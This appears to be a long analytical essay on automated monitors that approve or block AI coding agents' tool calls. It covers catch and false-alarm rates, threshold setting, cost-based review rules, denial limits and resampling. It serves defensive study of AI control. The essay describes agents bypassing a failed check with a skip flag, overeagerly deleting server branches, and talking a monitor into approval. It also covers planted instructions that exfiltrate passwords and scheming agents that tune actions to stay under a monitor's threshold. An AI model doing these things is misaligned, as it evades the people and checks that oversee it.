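As released in April 2026, Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with its reasoning effort set to low. Trębacz and colleagues measured its convenience on requests that Codex users inside OpenAI had made and approved in March, and it approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% is a false-alarm rate only if the users were right to approve those requests, and people who click through many prompts probably approve some they shouldn't.

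Genuinely dangerous requests were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic to measure the catch rate, so the company used synthetic cases:

- **Overeagerness.** The reviewer denied 90.3% of cases in which an agent would transfer data without permission, weaken security or do something irreversible.
- **Prompt injection.** It denied 99.3% of cases in which planted instructions led the agent to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2%.
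- **MonitoringBench, hard set.** It caught 96.1% of the trajectories in this test.

The drop from 99.3% to 90.2% came from adding types of harm to the test. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because it rated them as not serious enough. The researchers often agreed, so some of the recorded misses may be labeling errors. On MonitoringBench, a trajectory counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any of its actions. That is easier than stopping the harmful step, because a mistaken objection to a harmless step would also count as a success.

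Vaughan (2026), in *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem*, reports that OpenAI updated Codex on 5 August with safer default settings for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. The published catch rates are from before that update.

### Google's policies

Google's check is meant for businesses whose agents handle refunds, email or bookings as well as code. It runs at a gateway between the agent and its model, rather than in the agent's own software. According to Google Cloud's *Overview*, the gateway intercepts each response in which the model proposes a tool call. It sends the proposal to a policy engine, together with the user's request, the conversation history, the list of available tools and the company's rules. A language model in the engine then judges whether the action matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If the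 action fails either test, the engine replaces the proposed call with a refusal and a reason, so the agent never receives the call.

Staff write the rules in ordinary English, and the engine doesn't translate them into a formal policy language. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* gives Google's example of a finance team's agent, whose one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to internal addresses until the official announcement. The engine allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. In a third case, a planning document contains a hidden instruction for the agent to delete the drafts in a folder. The engine denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

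To apply the rule in this example, the engine has to know the date of the announcement. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, advises companies to put such facts in the agent's standing instructions. She also warns that verdicts may vary because a language model produces them.

Google's documentation gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate, but customers can collect some evidence themselves. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a "dry run" mode, in which the engine records a verdict and a reason for every proposed call but blocks nothing. A company can read the log to see which legitimate actions the engine would have blocked. The log is less useful for estimating the miss rate, because the company would have to look for harmful actions among all those the engine allowed, and it might find few or none.

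Google's sample log entry also gives an idea of how much computation a review takes. To approve one refund, the model read 1,816 tokens and wrote 43, and it used no reasoning tokens. Almost all the computation goes into reading the context, as in Anthropic's fast stage.

The engine doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which an agent receives piece by piece while the model is still writing them. An operator has to turn streaming off for the check to work.

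### Why the figures do not give a ranking

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and Anthropic's caught 83%, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's is better, because the companies tested their reviewers on different kinds of actions. Anthropic used actions that its agents had really attempted and that somebody had noticed, while OpenAI used synthetic ones. Trębacz and colleagues don't state how many cases they used, so nobody can calculate an interval for the 90.3%. Anthropic's interval includes 90%.

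The convenience figures are percentages of different things. OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox, which was less than 0.1% of all the agent's actions. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of tool calls, and by default Claude Code has no sandbox where ordinary commands can run without review. OpenAI also relied on users' approvals to decide which actions were harmless, while Anthropic seems to have treated its whole sample of ordinary traffic as harmless.

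The choice of test can affect a monitor's miss rate more than the choice of product. Auto mode's miss rate was 5.7% on synthetic leaks, 17% on real overeager actions and 70.3% on the ambiguous tasks of Ji and colleagues. A company could make its monitor look excellent or useless by choosing which test to use.

Even running two products on the same cases may not show which has the better reviewer. In a prompt injection test commissioned by Anthropic, attacks succeeded less often against Claude Code than against Codex. But Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all of the attacks even with auto mode switched off, so the result is better evidence about the agents than about their reviewers. A fair comparison would give each reviewer the same proposed actions with the same conversations.

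### What the monitor should be shown

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much of the conversation a monitor should receive. Anthropic removes the results of tool calls and everything the agent has written except the calls themselves. OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what the monitor reads so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to approve an action. To finish its task, an agent may write that an action is safe because the user "implicitly approved it earlier". A monitor that reads this claim may accept it, and auto mode's main weakness is already that it tends to infer consent the user didn't give.

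Tool results are also dangerous because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The monitor never receives the file, so the text can't influence it. It receives the user's request and the command that sends passwords to a stranger, and it can block the command without knowing what prompted it.

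The monitor did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tool results. The company suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's version of events. Given only the tool calls, the monitor missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these trials. If it used the same 52 actions, a few cases could have decided the result.

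Removing the results also removes information that the monitor may need. If an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation. OpenAI's reviewer could read the list and check who owns the job, but anyone able to plant text in that list could include a message to the reviewer.

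OpenAI has some evidence that more context helps a reviewer. In its tests, GPT-5 caught more critical problems in code changes and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run the code than when it received only the change. This doesn't really contradict Anthropic's result, because the code reviewer could investigate for itself, while Anthropic's monitor got a longer transcript that included the agent's own account. Code reviewed for bugs is also less likely to have been written to mislead the reviewer.

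A compromise is to give the monitor more facts but get them from software that neither the agent nor an attacker controls. Auto mode has moved in this direction since March by checking whether a repository is public and whether it has uncommitted work. Anthropic also lets a company write its own program that attaches a note to the result of a tool call. This approach seems better than either showing the monitor everything or withholding these facts, though somebody has to anticipate which facts will matter. Anthropic has made one exception and now gives the monitor free text from CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, so anyone who can edit that file can also influence the monitor.

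#### When the user's words go missing

Anthropic's design uses the user's messages as evidence of what the user wants, but this evidence can be lost in a long session. If a user says "don't push", the monitor should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. The restriction is recorded only in the conversation, however, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to fit the model's limits. If it drops that message, the monitor can no longer enforce the restriction. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

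When an agent delegates part of a task to a subagent, its instructions take the place of the user's messages in the subagent's conversation, so a monitor that treats them as the user's words will treat every delegated task as authorised. Anthropic therefore has the monitor review the instructions before the subagent starts, while it can still compare them with what the user said. The monitor also reviews the subagent's work at the end, in case planted instructions have misdirected the subagent along the way. By then the actions have run, so if the monitor flags a problem, the harness only adds a warning to the subagent's report.

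#### The agent's hidden reasoning

Many models write a chain of thought, usually hidden from users, before they answer. Neither Anthropic's monitor nor OpenAI's reviewer receives this text. Developers can run separate monitors that read it, and both companies describe such monitors as a complement to checking actions.

A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought may detect a harmful purpose behind an action that looks ordinary. For instance, an agent might add a harmless-looking line to a configuration file because it plans to use the line later to get around a restriction. A monitor that reads only actions would have little basis for flagging the change. Trębacz and colleagues recommend monitoring the chain of thought to guard against scheming.

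A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can miss problems because the agent may not write down its real reasons. A monitor that reads only actions doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, so it can block a deletion that breaks a rule whatever the agent wrote beforehand. Reading the reasoning also does little about overeagerness, because an overeager agent has no hostile plan to reveal. Its reasoning will usually sound like a sensible attempt to solve the user's problem, and may lead the monitor to approve an action it should block, as Anthropic feared the agent's visible messages might.

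### Which model should do the reviewing

Stronger models generally make better judges. Trębacz and colleagues report this for their own reviewer but give no figures. *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark of models that write web pages, compared three Claude models with human judges on 200 samples. Depending on the task, the correlation with human scores was 0.93 to 0.96 for Opus 4.5 (the strongest), 0.88 to 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.76 to 0.81 for Haiku 4.5 (the smallest). Opus cost $4.66 per sample and Haiku $1.02. These results support the general trend but not any particular catch rate for a monitor, because judging whether a web page works is different from judging whether a user agreed to a deletion.

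The argument for using a weaker, trusted model as the monitor is that operators can't rely on an untrusted model to report deliberate harm. This is clearest when the monitor is a copy of the agent. A separate copy isn't under pressure to finish the task, but it may misread an ambiguous request the same way the agent did. If the model has goals of its own, the copy probably shares them and could approve an action that serves them.

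Neither company bases its choice mainly on this concern. Anthropic's default monitor is a mid-sized model that often reviews the work of a larger one. That would suit an operator who trusts smaller models more, but Anthropic says it chose the design for cost, speed and accuracy. Claude Code's documentation says that when the default model isn't available, the session's own model does the reviewing, except in sessions that use one of Anthropic's Fable models, where an Opus model takes over. This fallback is reasonable for catching overeagerness and honest mistakes, where understanding the situation matters most, but it would be a poor check against sabotage.

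Operators who prefer a weaker model can compensate to some extent. They can give it more time, as Anthropic does with the reasoning stage, or supply facts it couldn't work out from the command. They can also limit it to easy decisions. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a check of this kind for Claude Code. According to Vorwerck, a small model approved the routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person. The small model still had to recognise which actions were sensitive. If it mistook a dangerous action for a routine one, the action ran without human review.

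## Setting the threshold for blocking

Nuro's small model separated routine actions from sensitive ones, so someone had to choose a cut-off. Many monitors score how suspicious an action looks, and the harness blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The threshold determines how many harmless actions the operator will block to stop one harmful one.

### From a score to a verdict

*Trust No Tool* (2026) describes one way to get a score from a language model. The model reads a proposed tool call and can label it "low risk" or "high risk". The software looks up the probability that the model assigns to each label and computes:

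score = P(high risk) / (P(high risk) + P(low risk))

If the model gives "high risk" a probability of 0.03 and "low risk" 0.27, the score is 0.1. The software rejects the call if the score reaches the threshold. The researchers tuned the threshold on training cases, using a measure that also gives credit for running harmless calls, because otherwise a check that rejected everything would look perfect. Anthropic instead adjusts its fast stage with a written instruction to err on the side of blocking.

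Lowering the threshold may block more actions, never fewer. If any of the newly blocked actions are harmful, the miss rate falls, and if any are harmless, the false-alarm rate rises. Raising the threshold does the reverse, so changing the threshold can't reduce both error rates at once.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, measured this trade-off for an agent that operates a desktop computer. Their monitor looks for signs that a task is going to fail, such as long, repetitive runs, so its catch rate is the share of failed tasks it flags, not the share of harmful actions. At its strictest setting, it caught 28% of failures and raised false alarms on 2.4% of successful tasks. The catch rate rose to 42% with 6.6% false alarms, and to 61% with 15.9%. Returns diminished, as the first 28 points of catch rate added 2.4 points of false alarms and the last 18 or so added more than 9.

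An ROC curve plots a detector's catch rate against its false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), an article about software that detects computer break-ins, Axelsson points out that every ROC curve runs from 0% on both rates, where the detector flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. A detector that flags at random falls on the straight line between those two points, so a useful detector has to be above that line.

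Some published checks for agents are not much better than flagging cases at random. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven checks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, with GPT-4o as the model. One of them, Sentinel, missed only 5% of the risky cases but flagged 90% of the harmless ones. Flagging 90% of all cases at random would have missed 10% of the risky ones. The paper's own method did better than Sentinel on both measures, with 4% misses and 37% false alarms. It could improve on both because it is a different monitor, with its own trade-off curve between misses and false alarms.

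A better source of information can have the same effect. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored models as they solved mathematics problems and raised an alarm when a score crossed a fixed threshold. With the false-alarm target near 30%, scores from a separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while scores based on the solver's confidence in its words caught about half.

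Developers often summarise a monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold an operator needs. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a model's internal activity. One had an AUROC of 0.92 on runs in which the agent might obey a planted instruction. When Gao set its threshold to keep false alarms within 5%, the monitor caught none of the 38 harmful cases. The test was small (Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases), but a false-alarm rate of 5% is already more than ten times the rate that Anthropic reports.

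### A million checked actions

Anthropic published an 83% catch rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate for its two-stage monitor. Suppose a monitor with those rates checks a million actions, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, a proportion invented for this example. The monitor catches 83 of the 100 harmful actions and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000. Only 83 of the roughly 4,083 alarms are real, which is about 2%.

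The next table repeats the calculation for other proportions of harmful actions, with the same error rates throughout.

| Harmful actions per million | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 10 | about 8 | about 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users whose computers wrote a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day, each affecting about ten records, would leave traces in 2 of every 100,000 records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. People who judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare break-ins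 are commit the base-rate fallacy.

He concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed break-ins do. The same is true in the example of a million actions. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful actions, the share of alarms that were real would rise only from 2% to 2.4%. If it caught 83 but raised a tenth as many false alarms, the share would rise to 17%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 12,000.

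Whether it is acceptable for only 2% of alarms to be real depends on who has to deal with them. Axelsson assumed a single security officer who also had other duties. Based on studies of power stations and factories, he thought operators would lose faith in a device long before 98% of its alarms were false, and would then ignore the real ones too. In auto mode, most alarms go to the agent. According to Anthropic, a false alarm makes the agent retry once, and it usually finds another way to do the job. Four thousand retries in a million actions seem tolerable if 83 harmful actions are stopped, but interrupting a person 4,000 times might not be.

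An action that the monitor allows may still be harmful. In the example, 17 of the roughly 996,000 allowed actions are harmful. That is about 1 in 59,000, or about a sixth of the rate without the monitor.

The chance of a false alarm is 10% in a session of 26 harmless calls, and it grows quickly in longer tasks. If each harmless action has a probability f of being blocked and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false block in n actions is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.4% and n = 500, this is about 86.5%, and a task of that length has two false blocks on average. To keep the probability below 10% over 500 actions, f would have to be about 0.02%.

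Real errors are probably not independent, since a monitor that wrongly blocks a command once may block it every time the agent repeats it. The false blocks would then be concentrated in fewer tasks. Gao notes that without any assumption about dependence, the risk for a task of n actions could be as low as the risk for one action or as high as n times that, up to 100%. An operator who cares about interrupted tasks therefore has to measure them directly.

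### When to run, block or review

An operator has other options besides running an action or blocking it. Pattern recognition researchers have long studied when a machine should decline to answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a system that may reject a case instead of classifying it. In the version given in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system should abstain when its expected loss from answering is higher than the loss from abstaining.

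For an agent's action, abstaining means sending it for review. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, given everything the monitor knows. Let L be the loss if a harmful action runs, B the cost of blocking a harmless one, and R the cost of a review. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right, and that blocking a harmful action costs nothing. The expected costs are:

- run the action: p × L
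- block the action: (1 − p) × B
- review the action: R

The operator should run the action if p is below R/L, because the expected loss from running it, pL, is then less than R, the loss from reviewing it. The operator should block the action if p is above 1 − R/B, because the expected loss from blocking it, (1 − p)B, is then less than R. Between those two values, the operator should send the action for review. This range shrinks or disappears if R is nearly as large as B, the loss from a wrongful block.

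In an invented example, L = 100,000, B = 5 and R = 1, measured in units of the cost of one review. A harmful action therefore does damage equal to the cost of 100,000 reviews. The operator should run actions with p below 0.00001, block those above 0.8, and review everything in between. Without a reviewer, the operator would have to switch from running actions to blocking them at p = B/(L + B), about 0.00005. A perfect reviewer lets through most of the actions that the operator would otherwise block on slight suspicion.

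*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of each threshold p is on, so the monitor doesn't need an exact value. It doesn't have to distinguish a 1% chance of harm from a 50% chance, for example, because it sends both for review. But to apply the lower threshold, it must distinguish a risk of 1 in 200,000 from one of 1 in 20,000, and a monitor that rates actions as low, medium or high risk can't do that.

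Of the million actions, those that the monitor allowed still have a 1 in 59,000 chance of being harmful, or 0.000017, which is above the lower threshold. With these costs, the rule therefore implies that a person should review all of them. About 996,000 reviews would prevent 17 losses of 100,000 each, or 1.7 million in total. A person would then be approving every action again, and the calculation supports this only because it assumes that the person never makes a mistake or gets tired.

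*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor with a similar choice of responses. It examines an agent's whole plan before any step runs and can allow it, block it, ask the user to confirm it, or return it to the agent for revision. The monitor uses fixed rules to detect violations such as missing permissions, and a statistical model to estimate the risk from nine features of the plan, including its length, its cost and whether it contains irreversible steps. When a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, the monitor blocks it if the estimated risk is 0.75 or more, and otherwise asks the user to confirm it.

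On the synthetic test plans, adding the risk estimate raised the share of plans that received the right one of the four responses from 37% to 64%. It didn't improve the detection of unsafe plans, because the rules were already detecting them. By default, a plan that breaks no rule needs confirmation only if its estimated risk is 0.70 or more. Under Chow's rule, that threshold would make sense for a harm about 1.4 times as bad as having to ask for confirmation. Protection from worse harms has to come from the rules.

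### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Now suppose the reviewer catches only a share h of harmful actions but still never stops a harmless one. A review then costs R plus the expected loss from the harm that the reviewer misses, which is p(1 − h)L. It is cheaper than running the action when

R + p(1 − h)L < pL, or p > R/(hL).

It is cheaper than blocking when

R + p(1 − h)L < (1 − p)B, or p < (B − R)/((1 − h)L + B).

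With h = 1, the thresholds are the same as before. For imperfect reviewers, we can use the catch rates from Anthropic's August experiment, which were 89% for auto mode and, as Willison relays, 13.6% for the human reviewers. The other numbers are still invented.

| Share of harm the reviewer catches | Run if p is below | Review if p is between | Block if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
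| 89% | 0.000011 | 0.000011 and 0.00036 | 0.00036 |
| 13.6% | 0.00005 | never | 0.00005 |

When the reviewer's catch rate falls from 100% to 89%, the lower threshold hardly changes, but the upper one falls from 0.8 to less than 1 in 2,700 because L is so large. If an action has a 2% chance of being harmful, sending it to a reviewer who misses 11% of harmful actions leaves an expected loss of about 220, while the loss from blocking it is at most 5. An operator facing these losses should therefore block it. This supports auto mode's practice of blocking on every alarm even though few alarms are real, as long as the loss from a false block stays small.

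If the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, review isn't worthwhile at any value of p, because the lower limit given by the formulas (about 0.000074) is above the upper limit (about 0.000046). More generally, review is worthwhile for some value of p only if h is greater than R/B + R/L. With these costs, the reviewer has to catch just over 20% of harmful actions. If a wrongful block cost 10 instead of 5, the operator would have more reason to avoid blocking, so a reviewer who caught 13.6% would be useful for a narrow range of p.

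The assumption that the reviewer never stops a harmless action matters little here if the reviewer is a good model. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% would add about 0.02 to the cost of each review. A more serious problem is that h may change with the threshold. If an operator lowers the threshold and sends a person ten times as many requests, that person will probably check each one less carefully. Review can then become worthless while the operator is relying on it more. The formulas treat h as fixed, so the operator would have to measure it again at the new workload.

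### Estimating the probability of harm

Chow's rule gives the best decisions only if p is right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that these probabilities can't be known exactly in practice. A monitor's score usually isn't a probability. Developers can calibrate it by adjusting it until, for example, about 70% of the test cases that score 0.7 are harmful. Hossain and colleagues did this for their risk estimate.

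A score calibrated on a test set can still be far too high in deployment. Suppose half the test cases are harmful and an action scores 0.99, which means odds of 99 to 1 that it is harmful. If only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful in deployment, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. An operator who knows how common harmful actions are in deployment can correct for this if the harmful and harmless actions in the test resemble the real ones.

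That proportion can't be determined from the logs alone. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) warns that the share of actions a check blocks is not an error rate, and that measuring errors requires examples with known labels or an independent judgement of each case. The monitor blocks 0.408% of the million actions, and would block 0.400% if none were harmful. That difference is too small to detect, because Anthropic's sample of 10,000 calls only narrows the false-alarm rate to between about 0.3% and 0.5%.

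An easier approach is to leave p aside and choose a threshold that limits false alarms, since harmless actions are plentiful. This means scoring a sample of known harmless cases and setting the threshold at or near the highest score. If 5% of all harmless cases scored above some level, the chance that none of m independent cases would score that high is 0.95ᵐ. This falls below 5% when m reaches 59, so Gao gives 59 as the smallest sample that can support a 5% limit with 95% confidence. By the same formula, a limit of 0.4% needs about 750 cases. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten cases.

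This guarantee doesn't cover how many harmful actions the monitor misses. A similar guarantee that the miss rate is below 5% would require at least 59 harmful cases, even if the monitor caught every one. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions, which is too few.

Even the false-alarm guarantee holds only while the agent's work resembles the sample used to set the threshold. Schirmer and colleagues state this assumption, which can fail quickly. Gao chose thresholds that should have kept false alarms below 10%, but the rate on the test cases was between 18.7% and 20%. When Kumar and colleagues applied their monitor to an agent with a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled. Operators who replace an agent's model should therefore expect to set the threshold again, and some do this every few weeks.

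#### Deliberate harm

The lack of real cases of sabotage also makes p hard to estimate, and finding none is weak evidence that p is low. If someone examines n independent actions and finds no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. In the example, a perfect review stops being worthwhile when p falls below 0.00001. Showing that p is below that level would take about 300,000 actions with no sabotage, and the examiner would have to recognise sabotage every time. A model that waits for a particular opportunity would also break the assumption of independence, because its good behaviour before then would reveal little about what it would do later.

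The catch rate is also uncertain. Axelsson reviewed a US military-funded evaluation of intrusion detectors and noted that their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks. He expected intruders to vary their methods once they could study a commercial product. A monitor tuned on known examples of sabotage may likewise be much worse at catching new kinds.

The probability of harm, p, may even depend on the threshold. A scheming agent that roughly knows what the monitor blocks could choose actions that it expects to score just below the threshold. Low-scoring actions would then be more dangerous than past data suggested, and if the operator lowered the threshold, the agent could adjust again. Alternatively, a strict threshold might leave the agent with no harmful action worth attempting, and p would fall. We can't tell from past data which would happen, because the data come from agents that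 were not responding to the threshold.

Kumar and colleagues do not claim that their monitor would work against such an agent. The agent could pace its output, avoid phrases that suggest difficulty and keep its runs short. They calibrated their limit on false alarms only on successful runs, so it would still hold for ordinary work, but the catch rate could fall to almost zero without any change in the number of alarms. They also recommend never training an agent against its own monitor, since this would teach it to avoid detection.

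Without estimating p, an operator can still use Chow's rule backwards to calculate how small p would have to be to justify running an action without review. If the action could do 100,000 times as much damage as a review costs, p would have to be below 1 in 100,000. Few people could defend an estimate that low for an agent about to delete a production database, so they would have reason to review every such deletion, whatever its score, if they had a reviewer who could recognise a bad one.

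## Retrying, resampling and handing over a blocked action

Blocking an action leaves the agent with an unfinished task. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with a flag that skips the check. Auto mode would block that second command. The harness could then explain the refusal to the agent, sample several new proposals from the same model, or hand the step to another model.

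### Denial with a reason

The agent keeps working after a refusal. In the deployment case, it should repair whatever failed the check or ask the user. It might instead treat the refusal like the failed check and try another way around. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative"; otherwise, it must stop and ask.

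Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. They don't separate false alarms from denials that stopped something dangerous. After a false alarm, the agent only needs to find another harmless way to reach a harmless goal, whereas an agent that was about to do damage may have to change its goal.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of telling agents why a call was blocked. The study used a monitor that checks tool calls against formal rules, and tested five fairly small models on simulated customer-service tasks. After a blocked call, agents received either a notice that the call had not run or a message that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. With the fuller message, agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions instead of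 5.5% (48 actions instead of 34), and blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Task success rose for four of the five models but fell for the largest, from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each model attempted each task only once per version, so chance may explain some of these differences.

These recovery rates are far below OpenAI's. The models were probably much weaker than the one in Codex, and some of the blocked calls, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, had no permissible version.

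Software can sometimes correct the call without the agent's help. Suppose an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, and the agent proposes to spend another 70. Sankar and colleagues' system can search for a similar call that the rules allow, such as spending 40, and prove that it complies. Among recorded refusals, 252 resulted from a wrong value, and the system found a repair for 88 of them in a median time of 2 milliseconds. The method needs a precise statement of which changes still serve the user's purpose, and a request like "clean up old branches" doesn't supply one.

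If the agent can't recover from a wrong block, it usually fails the task. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a monitor that enforces a checklist blocked 322 calls that the task authorised, over 1,242 harmless episodes. It let 175 of them through later, once the agent had completed a missing step such as asking for confirmation. It never approved the other 147, which occurred in 101 episodes, and 100 of those episodes failed.

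### Limits on repeated denials

A refused agent can try again, and each attempt gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an agent keeps proposing harmful actions, and the monitor has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is about 43% in three attempts (1 − 0.83³) and about 98% in twenty.

Both products therefore limit the number of denials. Claude Code pauses auto mode after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total, asks the user about the action, and resumes auto mode if the user approves it. Codex stops the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews. Any other outcome resets Codex's count of consecutive denials, so the second limit covers an agent that alternates between denied and acceptable requests.

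The independence assumption may overstate or understate the risk. A monitor that flags a harmful command once will probably flag it again, so an agent gains little by repeating it. But agents usually change their proposals after a refusal, and they also learn something from each refusal about what the monitor blocks.

If a monitor explains why it blocked an action, an honest agent can use the reason to comply, but an agent bent on harm can use it to look for a version that the monitor will accept. In a log, both may look like a series of modified requests that ends in approval. OpenAI watches for attempts to game its reviewer. Most of Claude Code's refusals give only a rule name, which reveals less than Codex's written rationales but probably also helps an honest agent less.

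The experiment by Sankar and colleagues gives weak evidence of this drawback. A language model judged the episodes afterwards and found a policy violation in 6.5% of them when agents received refusals with reasons, 5.6% when they received refusals without reasons, and 9.7% when there was no monitor. The researchers call this measure approximate, and the difference between the two kinds of refusal is small.

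False alarms also count towards the limits. If the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of each other, three false alarms in a row would almost never happen, but 20 would accumulate over about 5,000 checked actions. Three denials in a row therefore suggest either that the agent keeps trying to get a blocked action through or that the monitor keeps making the same mistake. Anthropic tells users that repeated denials for one destination usually mean the monitor lacks information about it, and advises them to add the destination to the trusted list.

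The limits do less when no user is present. In March, Anthropic wrote that a non-interactive session would end when it reached a limit. Under Anthropic's current documentation, the refused action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working unless the operator has provided another way to answer prompts. This keeps false alarms from ending long unattended jobs, but it also removes the cap on attempts in the sessions where a person is least likely to notice them.

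### What agreement among draws shows

Resampling works because models choose words partly at random, so proposals drawn from the same point in a task can differ. Suppose the agent that deleted the branches had proposed its next step five times. If four proposals listed the branches on the user's machine and one deleted branches from the server, the harness could treat the deletion as suspicious or run the more common proposal instead.

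The idea comes from work on question answering. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The method can work even if the model is right only 30% of the time, as long as its wrong answers are spread over many values.

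Researchers then used disagreement to detect errors. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, looks for statements that a model's other draws don't support. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in the same year, measures how much the draws differ in meaning. As *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains, software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so differences in wording don't count. If pᵢ is the share of draws in group i, the entropy is:

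H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Five samples with the same meaning have an entropy of 0 bits. If four share a meaning and one differs, the entropy is 0.72 bits, and if all five differ, it is 2.32 bits. Shell commands would have to be grouped by their effects, so that two different commands that make the same deletion count as one action.

Low entropy shows that a model is consistent, but it can be consistently wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that errors a model makes consistently and confidently remain hard to detect, even when semantic entropy is combined with the probabilities of individual tokens. For example, an overeager agent that has misread "clean up old branches" as permission to delete branches on the server may propose the deletion every time.

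Comparing an agent's runs is better for detecting mistakes than for correcting them. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching several documents. A majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. For three of the models, accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy from 74–82% to 87–88%, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. For the fourth model, the gain was about 1 point. According to Mehta, voting fails because early mistakes commit a run to the wrong path.

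Mehta's agents only searched and read, so repeating a whole run had no side effects. An agent that edits files or sends messages can't safely repeat a run outside a disposable copy of its environment, so its harness has to compare several proposals for the next step instead. *GraphACM* (2026) makes a similar comparison after the runs have finished, by merging equivalent states and checking whether the agent chose the same action from that state in each run. The comparison should include the arguments as well as the tool, because three proposals may all delete a branch but each name a different one. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that agents vary more in their arguments than in their choice of tools.

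### Three draws instead of one

If each draw is independently harmful with probability q, all k draws are harmful with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.2 and k = 3, a harness that always recognises a harmless proposal when there is one would reduce the chance of running a harmful action from 20% to 0.2³, or 0.8%.

The improvement depends on how the harness chooses among the three draws. A random choice is still harmful 20% of the time, the same as taking the first draw. At least one draw is harmful in 48.8% of cases, so an agent that could reliably fool the harness into choosing a harmful draw would raise the rate from 20% to 48.8%.

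A realistic monitor is somewhere between these extremes. Suppose it catches 83% of harmful draws, blocks 0.4% of harmless ones and makes independent errors. The harness runs the first draw that passes and gives up after three blocks. A harmful action then runs in 4.1% of cases, compared with 3.4% if the harness had stopped at the first block. The chance that nothing runs falls from 17% to 0.5%. The extra draws therefore let the agent finish more work at a slightly higher risk. For them to reduce risk, the harness would have to compare all three draws and pick the safest.

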